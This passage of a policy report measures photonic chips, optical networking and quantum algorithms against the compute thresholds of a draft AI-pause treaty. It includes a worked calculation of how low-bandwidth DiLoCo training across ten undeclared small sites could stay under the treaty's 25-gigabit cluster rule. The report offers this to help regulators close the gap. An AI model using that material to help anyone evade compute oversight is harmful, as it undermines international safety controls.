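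Nearly everything Q.ANT has demonstrated is inference rather than training. The largest model it has run is an image generator with 59 million parameters. One exception is a network of about 10,000 parameters that learned to reproduce a picture. The ready-made network layers in the company's software library cover only the forward pass, so a customer who wanted to train a model would have to build the remaining steps from basic multiplications or run them on another chip.

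The published test results come from Q.ANT, not from the Leibniz centre, which hosts the cards and is evaluating them on its own workloads.

The cards are also installed at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and in the data centres of IONOS, a German cloud provider. These installations show that the hardware works in an ordinary rack with ordinary software, which is progress for photonics, but they are weak evidence of speed. More than 30 engineering teams are developing models for the cards at IONOS, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026). The article also reports that combining photonic and electronic chips gave a four- to fivefold energy saving in Q.ANT's simulations, though the company's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, stressed that nobody had yet shown this on real hardware. Q.ANT also considers itself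 ready to fill an order for 100,000 processors. At the Gen 2 card's speed, these would together have 0.8 times the speed of one H100 and draw 15 megawatts.

In November 2026 Q.ANT presented an updated card, the NPU Gen 2+, at a supercomputing conference in Chicago (Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026)). The card ran a large language model together with an AMD graphics processor (GPU). It used light to perform a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, in place of a computationally demanding part of the model's attention mechanism. iXBT noted in *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) that the announcement gave no comparative figures for speed or power. The demonstration therefore shows that the combination works, but not that it is better than the GPU alone. Q.ANT's roadmap aims for 100 trillion operations a second, which at 16 bits would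 be a tenth of an H100's speed.

### Lightmatter's processor

The strongest measured results come from Lightmatter, a Californian company that described its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. The package contains six chips with four optical arrays of 128 × 128 cells, about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*. Temperature changes disturb the photonic components, so the transistors form circuits that constantly monitor and correct each one.

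Lightmatter's processor ran unmodified versions of an image classifier (ResNet), an early language model (BERT) and a network that plays Atari games. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard image test. They work for Lightelligence, a competitor of Lightmatter, so they had little reason to exaggerate the processor's performance. They describe it as a machine for inference.

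Most of this accuracy comes from the block-by-block rescaling of numbers described earlier and from an amplifier that boosts the analog result before the converter reads it. The amplifier lets the converter detect differences that would otherwise be smaller than its finest step, but it can also cut off the largest values.

Lightmatter gives the speed as 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. The conversion is

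65.5 × 16 = 1,048, and 1,048 / 15,824 = 0.066 H100-equivalents

Fifteen of these processors would match one H100, and 242 would reach the draft treaty's limit for a covered cluster. A full Lightmatter rack, with eight servers of eight processors each, provides 4.2 H100-equivalents. If one processor could train a model and ran at half its rated speed, it would need about 970 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

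The processor did run complete models in tests, but the 65.5 trillion operations per second looks like a peak rate, because it works out to one billion per second for each of the 65,536 cells in the four arrays. If Lightmatter counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two, the processor would be equivalent to 0.13 H100s.

The optical chip is also less energy-efficient. It performs about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100, even though the H100's rated power includes its main memory. Dumé (2025) reported in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that photonic chips from Lightmatter and Lightelligence matched electronic ones in raw performance. That is fair for accuracy, and for response time on some tasks, but not for operations per second.

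There are reasons to expect a successor to perform better. Lightmatter's control chips use a 12-nanometre process, which is several generations older than the H100's, and the team thinks an array could grow to 512 × 512 cells. Four arrays of that size at the same clock speed would equal 1.06 H100s. Lightmatter also argues that AI models need ever less precision, down to 4 bits today, and that this helps optics more than electronics because the energy that analog computing uses rises steeply with each extra bit.

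### PACE and other peer-reviewed chips

*Nature* published Lightmatter's paper alongside one on PACE, a processor from Lightelligence (Xizhi Technology in China). *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE as a 64 × 64 array with more than 16,000 photonic components and a clock speed of up to 1 gigahertz. PACE solves Ising problems, in which each of many linked elements must be set to one of two values so that the total energy is as low as possible. The optics multiply a vector of zeros and ones by a matrix, the electronics compare each result with a threshold to produce a new vector, and the cycle repeats until the values settle. Each cycle takes as little as 3 nanoseconds. The chip also adds controlled noise to help it escape from poor solutions.

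PACE is much faster than a GPU at this task, although the size of the advantage depends on the GPU. TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* gives the company's early claim of 117 times, which was relative to the RTX 3080, a graphics card for gamers. Dumé gives a factor of 500 over the best GPU systems. In each case the advantage is in latency, the time that one calculation takes from start to finish. Latency matters for Ising problems because every cycle has to wait for the previous one. A training step sends millions of tokens through the same weights, so what counts is the total number of operations per second, and PACE does not perform many. Its 4,096 cells can do at most 8.2 trillion operations a second at 1 gigahertz. At a generous 8 bits, that gives

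8.2 × 8 = 66, and 66 / 15,824 = 0.004 H100-equivalents

With one cycle every 3 nanoseconds, as in the Ising tests, the result is a third of that.

PACE's makers deserve credit for how they tested it. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) quotes one of the journal's reviewers, who observed that researchers in this field often extrapolate from small demonstrations to large systems, whereas all the data on PACE came from the complete machine. The company launched PACE in 2021 and followed it in March 2025 with a 128 × 128 card that fits a standard server slot. The newer card has over 40,000 photonic devices, according to Lightelligence's company profile. If it also runs at 1 gigahertz and 8 bits, it is equivalent to about 0.017 H100s.

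Other peer-reviewed chips of 2026 are much smaller. *LightIN* describes a programmable chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices at 1.92 trillion operations a second with 6.22 bits of precision. With so few cells, the chip would have to process tens of billions of vectors a second to reach that rate, so the figure probably reflects how fast the optics can carry signals, not how fast a computer could use the results. Each multiply-accumulate takes 1.875 picojoules, more than the 1.4 picojoules an H100 uses at 16 bits. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a rack-mounted processor with nine inputs and three outputs that performs 27 multiplications at a time. Developers can use it through PyTorch, a standard AI programming library.

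### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's machine shows the gap between a prototype and a projection most clearly, because the same paper gives both in detail. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which 16 tiny lights shine onto a liquid-crystal panel that holds 256 weights and reflects the light onto 16 detectors. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear function and send the result back to the lights, and the signal circulates until it stops changing. The signal stays analog between passes, which avoids much of the conversion overhead that limits other designs. The repetition also suppresses noise, because each pass pulls the signal back towards the same final state.

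The optical computer only suits models designed to work in this way, called equilibrium models. The team trained theirs on an ordinary computer, using a digital replica of the machine, and then copied the weights over at 9-bit precision. The optical computer classified small pictures of digits and clothes, and its classifications matched the replica's for 99.8% of them. However, the layer that compresses each picture to 16 numbers remained digital, and it has 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part. The team also ran a model with 4,096 optical weights by using the hardware 16 times in a row.

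One pass performs 512 operations in about 20 nanoseconds, so the peak rate is about 25.6 billion operations a second. At 9 bits, this is 0.000015 H100-equivalents. An answer needs about nine passes, which take 180 nanoseconds, but the team recorded the output for 6.4 microseconds to average out the noise. The sustained rate was therefore about 0.7 billion useful operations a second, 36 times less than the peak.

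Kalinin and colleagues project that a version with 100 million weights would perform 400 petaOPS (a petaOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second) at 8 bits, on 800 watts. That converts to a TPP of 3.2 million, or 202 H100-equivalents. The machine would need 390,000 times as many weights and passes 40 times as fast, and it would have to use every weight on every pass. They argue that all the components are already mass-produced and that their replica's accuracy supports the extrapolation. Both points are reasonable, but they concern inference. Liquid-crystal panels typically take milliseconds to change, so during training the optics would sit idle nearly all the time while new weights loaded. A rule based on TPP would count the projected machine as 202 H100s, although it might be unable to do any of the work a pause is meant to stop.

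### Neurophos's planned T100

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, makes the most striking claims for a photonic chip. Its Tulkas T100 would perform 470 petaOPS on 4-bit numbers, draw 1 to 2 kilowatts and carry 768 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*. The chip's core is a 1,000 × 1,000 array running at 56 gigahertz. The company says its modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than conventional ones, which is why so many would fit on a chip.

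The conversion runs as follows:

- TPP: 470,000 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 1,880,000
- H100-equivalents: 1,880,000 / 15,824 = 119
- multiple of the cluster limit: 1,880,000 / 253,184 = 7.4
- useful rate at 50% of peak: 235 petaOPS, or 2.35 × 10^17 operations a second
- time for 10^24 operations: 10^24 / (2.35 × 10^17) = 4.26 million seconds, or 49 days

On these figures, a single T100 could complete the largest training run that the draft treaty allows in seven weeks, if it could train.

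The 470 petaOPS figure is a projection, and apparently a peak. An array of 1,024 × 1,024 cells at 56 gigahertz would perform 117 petaOPS if no cell were ever idle. Two such arrays would reach 235 petaOPS and four would reach 470, and Neurophos has used both totals. The Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’ya optik rakip* gives 235 petaOPS at 675 watts for the T100, and TechRadar earlier reported 234 petaOPS and clock speeds above 100 gigahertz. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Tulkas T100 Server* describes a planned eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts and rated at 2,000 petaOPS, or 250 per chip.

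The server's rating also depends heavily on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, the same eight chips would reach only 1.6 petaOPS, or 0.2 each, presumably because the optical array can't work at that precision and the electronics beside it would do the arithmetic.

| Figure for one T100 | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 petaOPS, 4 bits | 1,880,000 | 119 | 49 days |
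| 250 petaOPS, 4 bits | 1,000,000 | 63 | 93 days |
| 235 petaOPS, 4 bits | 940,000 | 59 | 99 days |
| 0.2 petaOPS, 16 bits | 3,200 | 0.2 | 317 years |

Even low-precision training keeps some steps at higher precision, so a realistic training time for the T100 would lie between the extremes in the table, depending on how many steps had to use the slow 16-bit path.

Neurophos aims the T100 at prefill, the phase of inference in which a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write, and does not present it as a training chip. Prefill suits a large optical array because thousands of tokens pass through the same weights, so the chip rarely has to load new ones. The company's founder, Patrick Bowen, envisages a rack of 256 T100s working alongside a rack of Nvidia chips that would handle the rest. At its full projected speed, the T100 rack would count as about 30,000 H100s.

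Even for inference, the T100's numbers come from models of a chip that does not exist yet. Neurophos advertised for an engineer to help simulate the chip's functions, speed and power use (Duke Capital Partners, *Modeling Architect*). Supplying the chip with data would also be demanding, because one array at 56 gigahertz would take in 28 terabytes of 4-bit inputs every second, more than the main memory of Nvidia's newest chip can deliver. The T100 could still meet its design target of 119 H100-equivalents, but Lightmatter's figure of 0.066 is for a processor that already exists.

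### Nvidia's newest chip in the same calculation

Electronic chips have not stood still since the H100, which is about four years old. Its latest successor is called Rubin. Nvidia's specification, which Spheron copied in August 2026, gives one Rubin chip 35 petaOPS at 4 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. The first two give the same TPP:

35,000 × 4 = 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, and 140,000 / 15,824 = 8.8 H100-equivalents

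At 16 bits, the result is 4.0. These are dense rates, which count only multiplications that the chip performs. Advertisements often use a higher, "sparse" rate, which also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. SemiAnalysis put Rubin's 4-bit performance at 50 petaOPS sparse but 33.3 dense, slightly below the newer specification of 35. The headline claim that the T100 would be ten times as fast as Rubin fits the sparse figure. The T100's 470 would be 13 times the dense 35, and its 235 would be about seven times as much.

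The table puts the main machines on one scale. The rate for PACE is the calculated peak.

| Machine | Status | Rate (trillion operations per second) | Power | Task | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT NPU Gen 2 | On sale | 0.008 at 16 bits | 150 W | Mostly inference | 0.000008 |
| Microsoft prototype | Built | 0.026 at 9 bits | – | Inference, optimisation | 0.000015 |
| PACE | Built | 8.2 at 8 bits | – | Optimisation | 0.004 |
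| Lightmatter | Built | 65.5 at 16 bits | 80 W | Inference | 0.066 |
| Nvidia Rubin (electronic) | Current product | 35,000 at 4 bits | – | Training and inference | 8.8 |
| Neurophos T100 | Projected | 470,000 at 4 bits | 1–2 kW | Prefill | 119 |
| Microsoft, scaled up | Projected | 400,000 at 8 bits | 800 W | Inference | 202 |

Rubin chips can certainly train AI models, and two of them already exceed the draft treaty's limit for a covered cluster. That limit is 16 H100s, which would fill two typical servers. A standard rack of 72 Rubins is equivalent to 637 H100s, about 40 times the limit. At half of its 8-bit peak, that rack would perform 10^24 operations in 18 days, while a T100 that met every projection would take 49 days.

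From the H100 to Rubin, the capacity of a single Nvidia chip grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If that continued, one electronic chip would exceed the 16-unit limit about a year after Rubin and reach the T100's 119 H100-equivalents in just under five years. Even a fully successful T100 would therefore provide this capacity about five years before electronic chips are likely to.

A pause could change that comparison because the draft treaty restricts research on better AI chips. Electronic chips might stay at about Rubin's level while the agreement lasted. A photonic chip that the treaty didn't cover would then only have to beat Rubin, and its advantage would not shrink with each new generation of electronic chips.

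## Counting the effect of optical links between electronic chips

No photonic processor yet matches an H100, but optical links already connect the electronic chips in large AI clusters. These links don't change a cluster's TPP. However, the draft treaty's definition of a cluster also depends on network speed, so a regulator has to check that definition against the links companies now install.

### From copper cables to packaged optics

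Few alternatives improve on copper over a metre or two. A plain copper cable needs no power beyond what the chips at each end use to send and receive, roughly 5 picojoules per bit, and each pair of wires carries about 200 gigabits a second. Longer distances are a problem because signals in copper lose energy as heat. Fast signals lose more, partly because rapidly changing currents crowd into the surface of the metal, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Light in a glass fibre can travel for kilometres with little loss. Google therefore uses both in its TPU 8i, one of the AI chips it designs itself. Copper cables join the chips into groups of 32, and optical connections join the groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*.

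Most optical links start at a pluggable transceiver, a small module in the front panel of a network switch that turns electrical signals into light. The electrical signal has to cross the switch's circuit board to reach the module and can lose 22 decibels on the way, so less than 1% of its power arrives and the module needs extra electronics to restore it. Co-packaged optics converts the signal next to the switch chip. This reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves about 40% of the power, and each interface draws as little as 9 watts instead of 30, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*.

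The saving is smaller for whole switches. *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, from the cloud company Lambda, puts a standard switch at 7.0 kilowatts and the co-packaged version at 3.95. Both handle 115.2 terabits a second, so at full load they use 61 and 34 picojoules per bit. Sending one 16-bit number through the co-packaged switch still takes as much energy as about 390 multiply-accumulates on an H100.

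Lambda calculates that optical links would save 658 kilowatts in a cluster of 10,368 Nvidia GPUs, enough to run 470 more GPUs, or 4.5%. For 41,472 GPUs, which need an extra layer of switches, the gain is 7.6%. These are upper estimates because they count only the GPUs' own power and leave out their cooling. Standard switches would draw 10% as much power as the GPUs in the smaller cluster and 17% as much in the larger one, so even a network that used no power could free only enough for that many more GPUs. For a pause, this is a minor change, about as large as a few weeks of ordinary progress in chip design.

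### Switches that redirect light

An ordinary switch converts incoming light to electricity, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back to light. An optical circuit switch skips these steps. In Google's version, tiny mirrors tilt to send the beam from any input fibre to any output fibre, and the path stays in place until software changes it. The switch cannot route packets individually, but it uses little power and works at any data rate, because a mirror reflects fast and slow signals equally well.

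Google's mirror switches have 136 ports (Downing, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (2026)). According to the same article, a laboratory prototype from PsiQuantum, a company developing a quantum computer that uses photons, has only eight inputs and eight outputs but loses less light than rival switches. Low loss matters because every switch on a path reduces the light that reaches the receiver. PsiQuantum was offering samples in the autumn of 2026 and had disclosed no orders (Observer, *How PsiQuantum Executive Chairman Jeremy O’Brien Could Sell Optical Switches With AMD* (2026)).

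Google uses its switches to divide a pod of 9,600 chips into slices of any size and replace a failed chip with a spare without anyone touching a cable (ServeTheHome). Amin Vahdat, the head of Google's AI infrastructure, said in an interview that redirecting the light takes milliseconds (summarised by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈：Agent重塑基建、光网络突破、终极物理瓶颈和未来10年的算力形态*).

### Deployment in 2026

Pluggable transceivers are standard equipment. By Lambda's count, a data centre with 128,000 GPUs would need about 655,000 of them, or five per GPU. Google has used mirror switches for years. Co-packaged optics is newer. Nvidia began shipping its Spectrum-X version to selected partners in June 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*) and announced full production in August. In November, Lambda connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged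 switches, which the two companies call the first large-scale deployment. In Lambda's benchmarks, throughput was the same as with pluggable modules, while delays were 4% to 10% shorter (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). So the main benefits so far are lower power use and fewer parts that can fail, rather than faster training.

Broadcom is shipping small numbers of a 51.2-terabit switch that uses up to 70% less power than pluggable modules. The research firm TrendForce expects volumes to rise in 2027 and 2028 if manufacturers can make enough working optical engines and get enough advanced packaging, for which they compete with AI chip makers (聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*).

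Google has published the largest figures for chips working together. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) gives the limits below for the TPU 8t, a training chip, and for Nvidia's Rubin on the same network. These limits are what the network supports, and Google may have installed less. One TPU 8t performs 12.6 petaOPS at 4 bits, or 3.2 H100-equivalents.

| Chips joined by the network | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
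|---|---|---|
| One TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 31,000 |
| TPU 8t in one data centre | 134,000 | 430,000 |
| TPU 8t across several sites | over 1 million | over 3.2 million |
| Rubin in one data centre | 80,000 | 710,000 |
| Rubin across several sites | 960,000 | 8.5 million |

At the efficiency the draft treaty assumes, one full pod would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in nine hours, and 134,000 chips would reach it in 40 minutes. All these chips are electronic, and inspectors could count them by the same methods as any others.

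### Exchanging gradients between two sites

Suppose two sites train a model with 50 billion parameters, each on half of the data. Before updating the weights, each site needs the other's gradients. At two bytes per gradient, that is 100 gigabytes, or 800 gigabits, in each direction. If each step uses 4 million tokens, the six-FLOP rule gives

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per step

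Two sites with 16 H100s each, the most a site could have undeclared, would compute a step in 38 seconds, while two sites with 5,000 each would take 0.12 seconds.

| Link between the sites | Time to exchange gradients | Compared with a 38-second step | Compared with a 0.12-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 21 times as long | 6,600 times |
| 5 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 4.2 times | 1,300 times |
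| 25 Gbit/s | 32 seconds | 0.84 times | 260 times |
| 100 Gbit/s | 8 seconds | 0.21 times | 66 times |
| 800 Gbit/s (one modern port) | 1 second | 0.03 times | 8 times |
| 115.2 Tbit/s (one full switch) | 0.007 seconds | 0.0002 times | 0.06 times |

The size of the model makes no difference to these ratios, since a larger model lengthens the step and the exchange equally. If the two sites together perform C useful operations a second and use T tokens per step, the exchange takes as long as the step when the bandwidth is

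B = 16C / 6T

The small pair reaches this point at 21 gigabits a second and the large pair at 6.6 terabits a second. Faster chips therefore need faster links, though larger batches of tokens lower the link speed required.

Distance matters much less than bandwidth here. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres in fibre, which is negligible for a 38-second step and tolerable for a 0.12-second one. However, developers also split single layers of a model across chips. Those chips have to exchange results many times within each step, so their traffic has to stay inside a building.

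### Testing the 25-gigabit rule

The draft treaty counts chips together towards its cluster limits if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners have networked them to run workloads together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

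The number is more effective against conventional training than that reasoning suggests. If the chips wait during each exchange, two 16-H100 sites with a 25-gigabit link need 70 seconds per step, while one site alone needs 76, so the second site barely helps. With a 5-gigabit link, the pair takes 198 seconds, and one site alone would be faster. The margin is not large, though. Doubling the batch to 8 million tokens halves the bandwidth at which a second site becomes useful, and a developer can hide part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still computing others.

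Faster optical links cannot get around the rule, because they take a cluster further above the bandwidth limit. A single 800-gigabit port has 32 times the permitted bandwidth. Each TPU 8t has 400 gigabits a second for traffic outside its pod (ITPro, *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026), which is 16 times the limit.

The rule works poorly against training over slow links. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains by itself for many steps, and then the sites exchange only the total change in their weights. If the two small sites did this every 100 steps over a 2-gigabit-per-second link, they would compute for 63 minutes and then communicate for less than seven minutes, so they would keep 90% of their speed. The traffic would average about 2 terabytes a day in each direction, an amount that an ordinary backup service could also produce.

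*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres with one-second steps. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time takes 183 gigabits a second with conventional training and 3.0 with Decoupled DiLoCo, or 0.75 if the sites send 4-bit numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger test, in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. This is good evidence that the method works at a useful size, but weaker evidence that it works across dozens of sites or for the largest models.

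Ten undeclared sites with 16 H100s each could therefore reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days, plus some loss from the less frequent exchanges. At 2 gigabits a second per site, their links would total 20 gigabits a second, which is under the limit. With 20 sites, the total would be 40 gigabits a second and the bandwidth condition would apply. The memory limit would not stop the ten sites either, because the 1,280 gigabytes allowed at each site can hold a model with 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes per weight.

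Such a network would still legally be a cluster, because its owners had connected it to run a workload together. But while an inspector can establish bandwidth by looking at the equipment, establishing a joint workload requires knowing what the chips are doing. Lowering the limit to 1 gigabit would not solve this, because the limit would then cover many ordinary internet connections, and the 4-bit version could still stay below it. The problem comes from training methods and would exist even if every link were copper.

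The opposite error, counting unrelated chips as one cluster, will become more common as fast fibre spreads. Two unrelated companies with ten H100s each might both have 100-gigabit internet lines. The draft does not say whether having those lines is enough to make their chips a cluster, or whether the companies must also use them to connect the chips. For chips in different places, common ownership or a shared job would be a better test, with high bandwidth as a reason to investigate.

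Optical circuit switches raise a different difficulty at declared sites, because they let software change the connections between chips in milliseconds. The draft requires governments to list these connections in a register and update it every 90 days. Groups of chips that were separate during an inspection, each running finished models, could become one training cluster without any new cable. The register would therefore have to record every connection the switches could make. Any limit on bandwidth between groups would also have to be physical, such as a missing fibre, rather than a setting.

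### Many sites or a few very large ones

Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre can offer. Nvidia sells equipment that links distant data centres into one AI supercomputer (Network World's *Nvidia unveils Spectrum-X networking platform designed to connect millions of GPUs*). If power is the constraint, the obvious answer is to build where electricity is available and connect the sites with fibre.

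Large single sites still have an advantage because the best links are short. A TPU 8t has 48 times as much bandwidth inside its pod as outside it. Vahdat says that even placing accelerators and their supporting processors in separate buildings would add hundreds of microseconds of delay, raise costs and make reliability harder to maintain. Co-packaged optics also helps single sites by freeing power for more chips.

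The two views are compatible at the frontier. Companies have reason to build each site as large as its power supply allows and then link several sites together. Spreading a training run this way does little to hide it. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a company would have to split a million TPU 8t chips among about 320 sites to keep each one below that size.

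Better links matter most for sites of around 1,000 H100s, which the drafters are unsure anyone could find. One such site could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so its owner would have little need to connect it to others. If a pause instead set its ceiling at GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one site would need 234 days to reach it, and ten sites joined by fast optical links could do so in a little over three weeks.

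## Judging whether a quantum computer could train a large model

No known quantum algorithm would train a large AI model faster than electronic chips do, and bigger quantum computers would not change that by themselves. A photonic processor does the same arithmetic as an electronic chip, so its problems are mostly engineering problems. A quantum computer does ordinary arithmetic extremely slowly, so it could be faster only with an algorithm that needs far fewer operations. It would also have to load the training data, run long enough without errors, and output the trained weights in a usable form.

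### The speedup for linear equations

Most hopes for quantum machine learning go back to HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008. It addresses the equation Ax = b, where A is a known n × n table of numbers, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the unknown list. An ordinary computer needs n steps just to write x down. The number of steps in HHL grows roughly as

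log(n) × κs / ε

Here, s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the error the user will accept, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio between A's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The logarithm appears because n amplitudes fit into log₂ n qubits, so 30 qubits can hold the whole solution to a billion equations.

Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015) lists four conditions for this speedup. The machine must load b quickly. It must also apply A quickly, which usually means that A is mostly zeros. κ must stay small as n grows. The user must settle for limited information about x, because measuring 30 qubits gives only 30 bits, and finding one entry of x generally takes about n runs, or a billion in this example. If any of these steps takes time proportional to n, the exponential speedup is lost.

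The conditions also narrow HHL's advantage over ordinary computers. HHL gives partial answers about well-behaved equations, so it should be compared with the best classical (non-quantum) algorithm for the same partial answer. Aaronson's example is a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a new item belongs to, in about log(mn)/ε steps for m items with n features each. It can prepare its quantum states quickly only if the entries in each list are of similar size, but in that case an ordinary computer can sample a few entries at random and get the answer in about log(mn)/ε² steps. With an error ε of 1%, the quantum advantage is a factor of 100, and a quantum computer's operations are slower by much more than that, so it would take longer overall.

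### Classical algorithms that removed claimed speedups

One quantum algorithm seemed to meet all of Aaronson's conditions. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed it to recommend products from a partial table of customers' ratings, and they specified the data structure that would load the table. Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could come close, but instead found one that is only polynomially slower. The data structure undermined the claimed quantum advantage because it also lets an ordinary computer pick entries with probability proportional to their squares, just as measuring the quantum state would.

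Researchers soon extended the trick to other tasks, including some linear systems, and called it dequantization. How much of a quantum advantage it leaves was unclear until October 2026, when Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, settled the worst case. The cost depends on a number ρ whose square is roughly the number of independent patterns in the table. A quantum computer needs about ρ look-ups and the best classical algorithms need about ρ⁴, and no classical algorithm can do much better on the hardest tables. With ρ = 1,000, that is a thousand look-ups against a trillion. (The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central proof, so the theory of quantum algorithms may now advance faster than it used to.)

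That gap is large, but it leaves out the work of loading the table into quantum memory. The hardest tables have about ρ⁴ entries, so the classical algorithm takes little more work than reading every entry once, which loading the quantum memory also requires. The quantum computer would therefore have an advantage only if it used the same table many times, but in training the weights change at every step.

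Dequantization has limits. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, found that Tang-style algorithms perform well on very large tables with few independent patterns and a small κ. Real data are often mostly zeros and contain many patterns, which suits quantum algorithms better. Tang's result ruled out one family of claims, so proposals outside that family have to be judged separately.

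### A proposal for training large sparse networks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the most direct proposal in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Their method turns many training steps into one system of linear equations and solves it with a variant of HHL.

The difficulty is that training is not linear. Suppose a single weight u changes at each step by −0.1u + 0.02u². Treating u² as a second unknown, v, makes the change −0.1u + 0.02v, which is linear. But v needs its own equation, which contains u³. The method adds an unknown for each higher power up to some limit and drops the powers beyond it, which introduces a small error. It then combines the equations for all the steps into one linear system. For 100 billion weights, 100 steps and powers up to three, the system has about 10^35 unknowns.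 No electronic computer could store that many, but 117 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent each unknown with one amplitude.

Liu and colleagues prove that the running time grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of weights, multiplied by the number of training steps or its square. The proof requires that most weights are zero, that the change in each weight depends on only a few others, and that the training steps are small. Training must also be "dissipative", meaning that small errors shrink from one step to the next, which happens when the model's error curves upwards in nearly every direction around the current weights.

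They checked the last condition on ordinary computers. In an image classifier with 7 million weights, pruned to the largest 10%, their error estimate fell at first and later grew exponentially. Their remedy was to read out the weights every 100 steps and load them again. They examined a network of 103 million weights only just after pruning, when the curvature was mostly favourable. So there is decent evidence that real networks can meet this condition for a while, but nobody has run the quantum algorithm itself at a comparable size.

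Dequantization is unlikely to remove this proposal's speedup. A classical method that solved all equations of this type quickly could also simulate any quantum computer quickly, and few experts believe such a method exists. Liu and colleagues claim a speedup only over known ways of doing gradient descent, and they do not rule out another classical method that trains an equally good model.

For a pause, the scheme's starting point matters as much as its speed, because it begins with a dense network that electronic chips have already trained and then pruned. If the pause applied to that earlier training run, the quantum computer would have no network to work on.

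### Training a quantum circuit instead

A different approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable settings. The quantum computer runs the circuit, then an ordinary computer measures the error in the result and adjusts the settings. These circuits can be short, so for years they looked like the best use for early quantum computers.

Many trainable quantum circuits suffer from barren plateaus, where almost any change to the circuit's settings leaves the error nearly unchanged. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, attribute this to the size of the space in which the error is computed. The error is an overlap between two objects in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Two arbitrary directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the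 overlap is close to zero for nearly all settings. If the variance of the error across settings is 2^−n for n qubits, then at 50 qubits the typical difference between two settings is about 3 × 10^−8. Detecting that difference despite the randomness of measurement takes about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second, for one comparison.

Designers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit, for example to a few layers of gates with measurements on single qubits. Only a small part of the space then matters, but Cerezo and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can usually keep track of a small space. In all the standard designs they examined, the restriction that made the circuit trainable also let an ordinary computer simulate it, sometimes after an initial round of measurements on a quantum computer.

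This is a pattern across cases, and they do not claim to have proved it. They construct one artificial exception, and they note that carefully chosen starting points might work where random ones fail. A simulation that is feasible in theory can also take too much computation in practice. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) reports that researchers have since shown, by proof and demonstration, that a quantum model can be trained and can generate outputs beyond the reach of classical computers. None of this work offers a quantum circuit that could do what a large language model does.

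### Loading 15 trillion tokens

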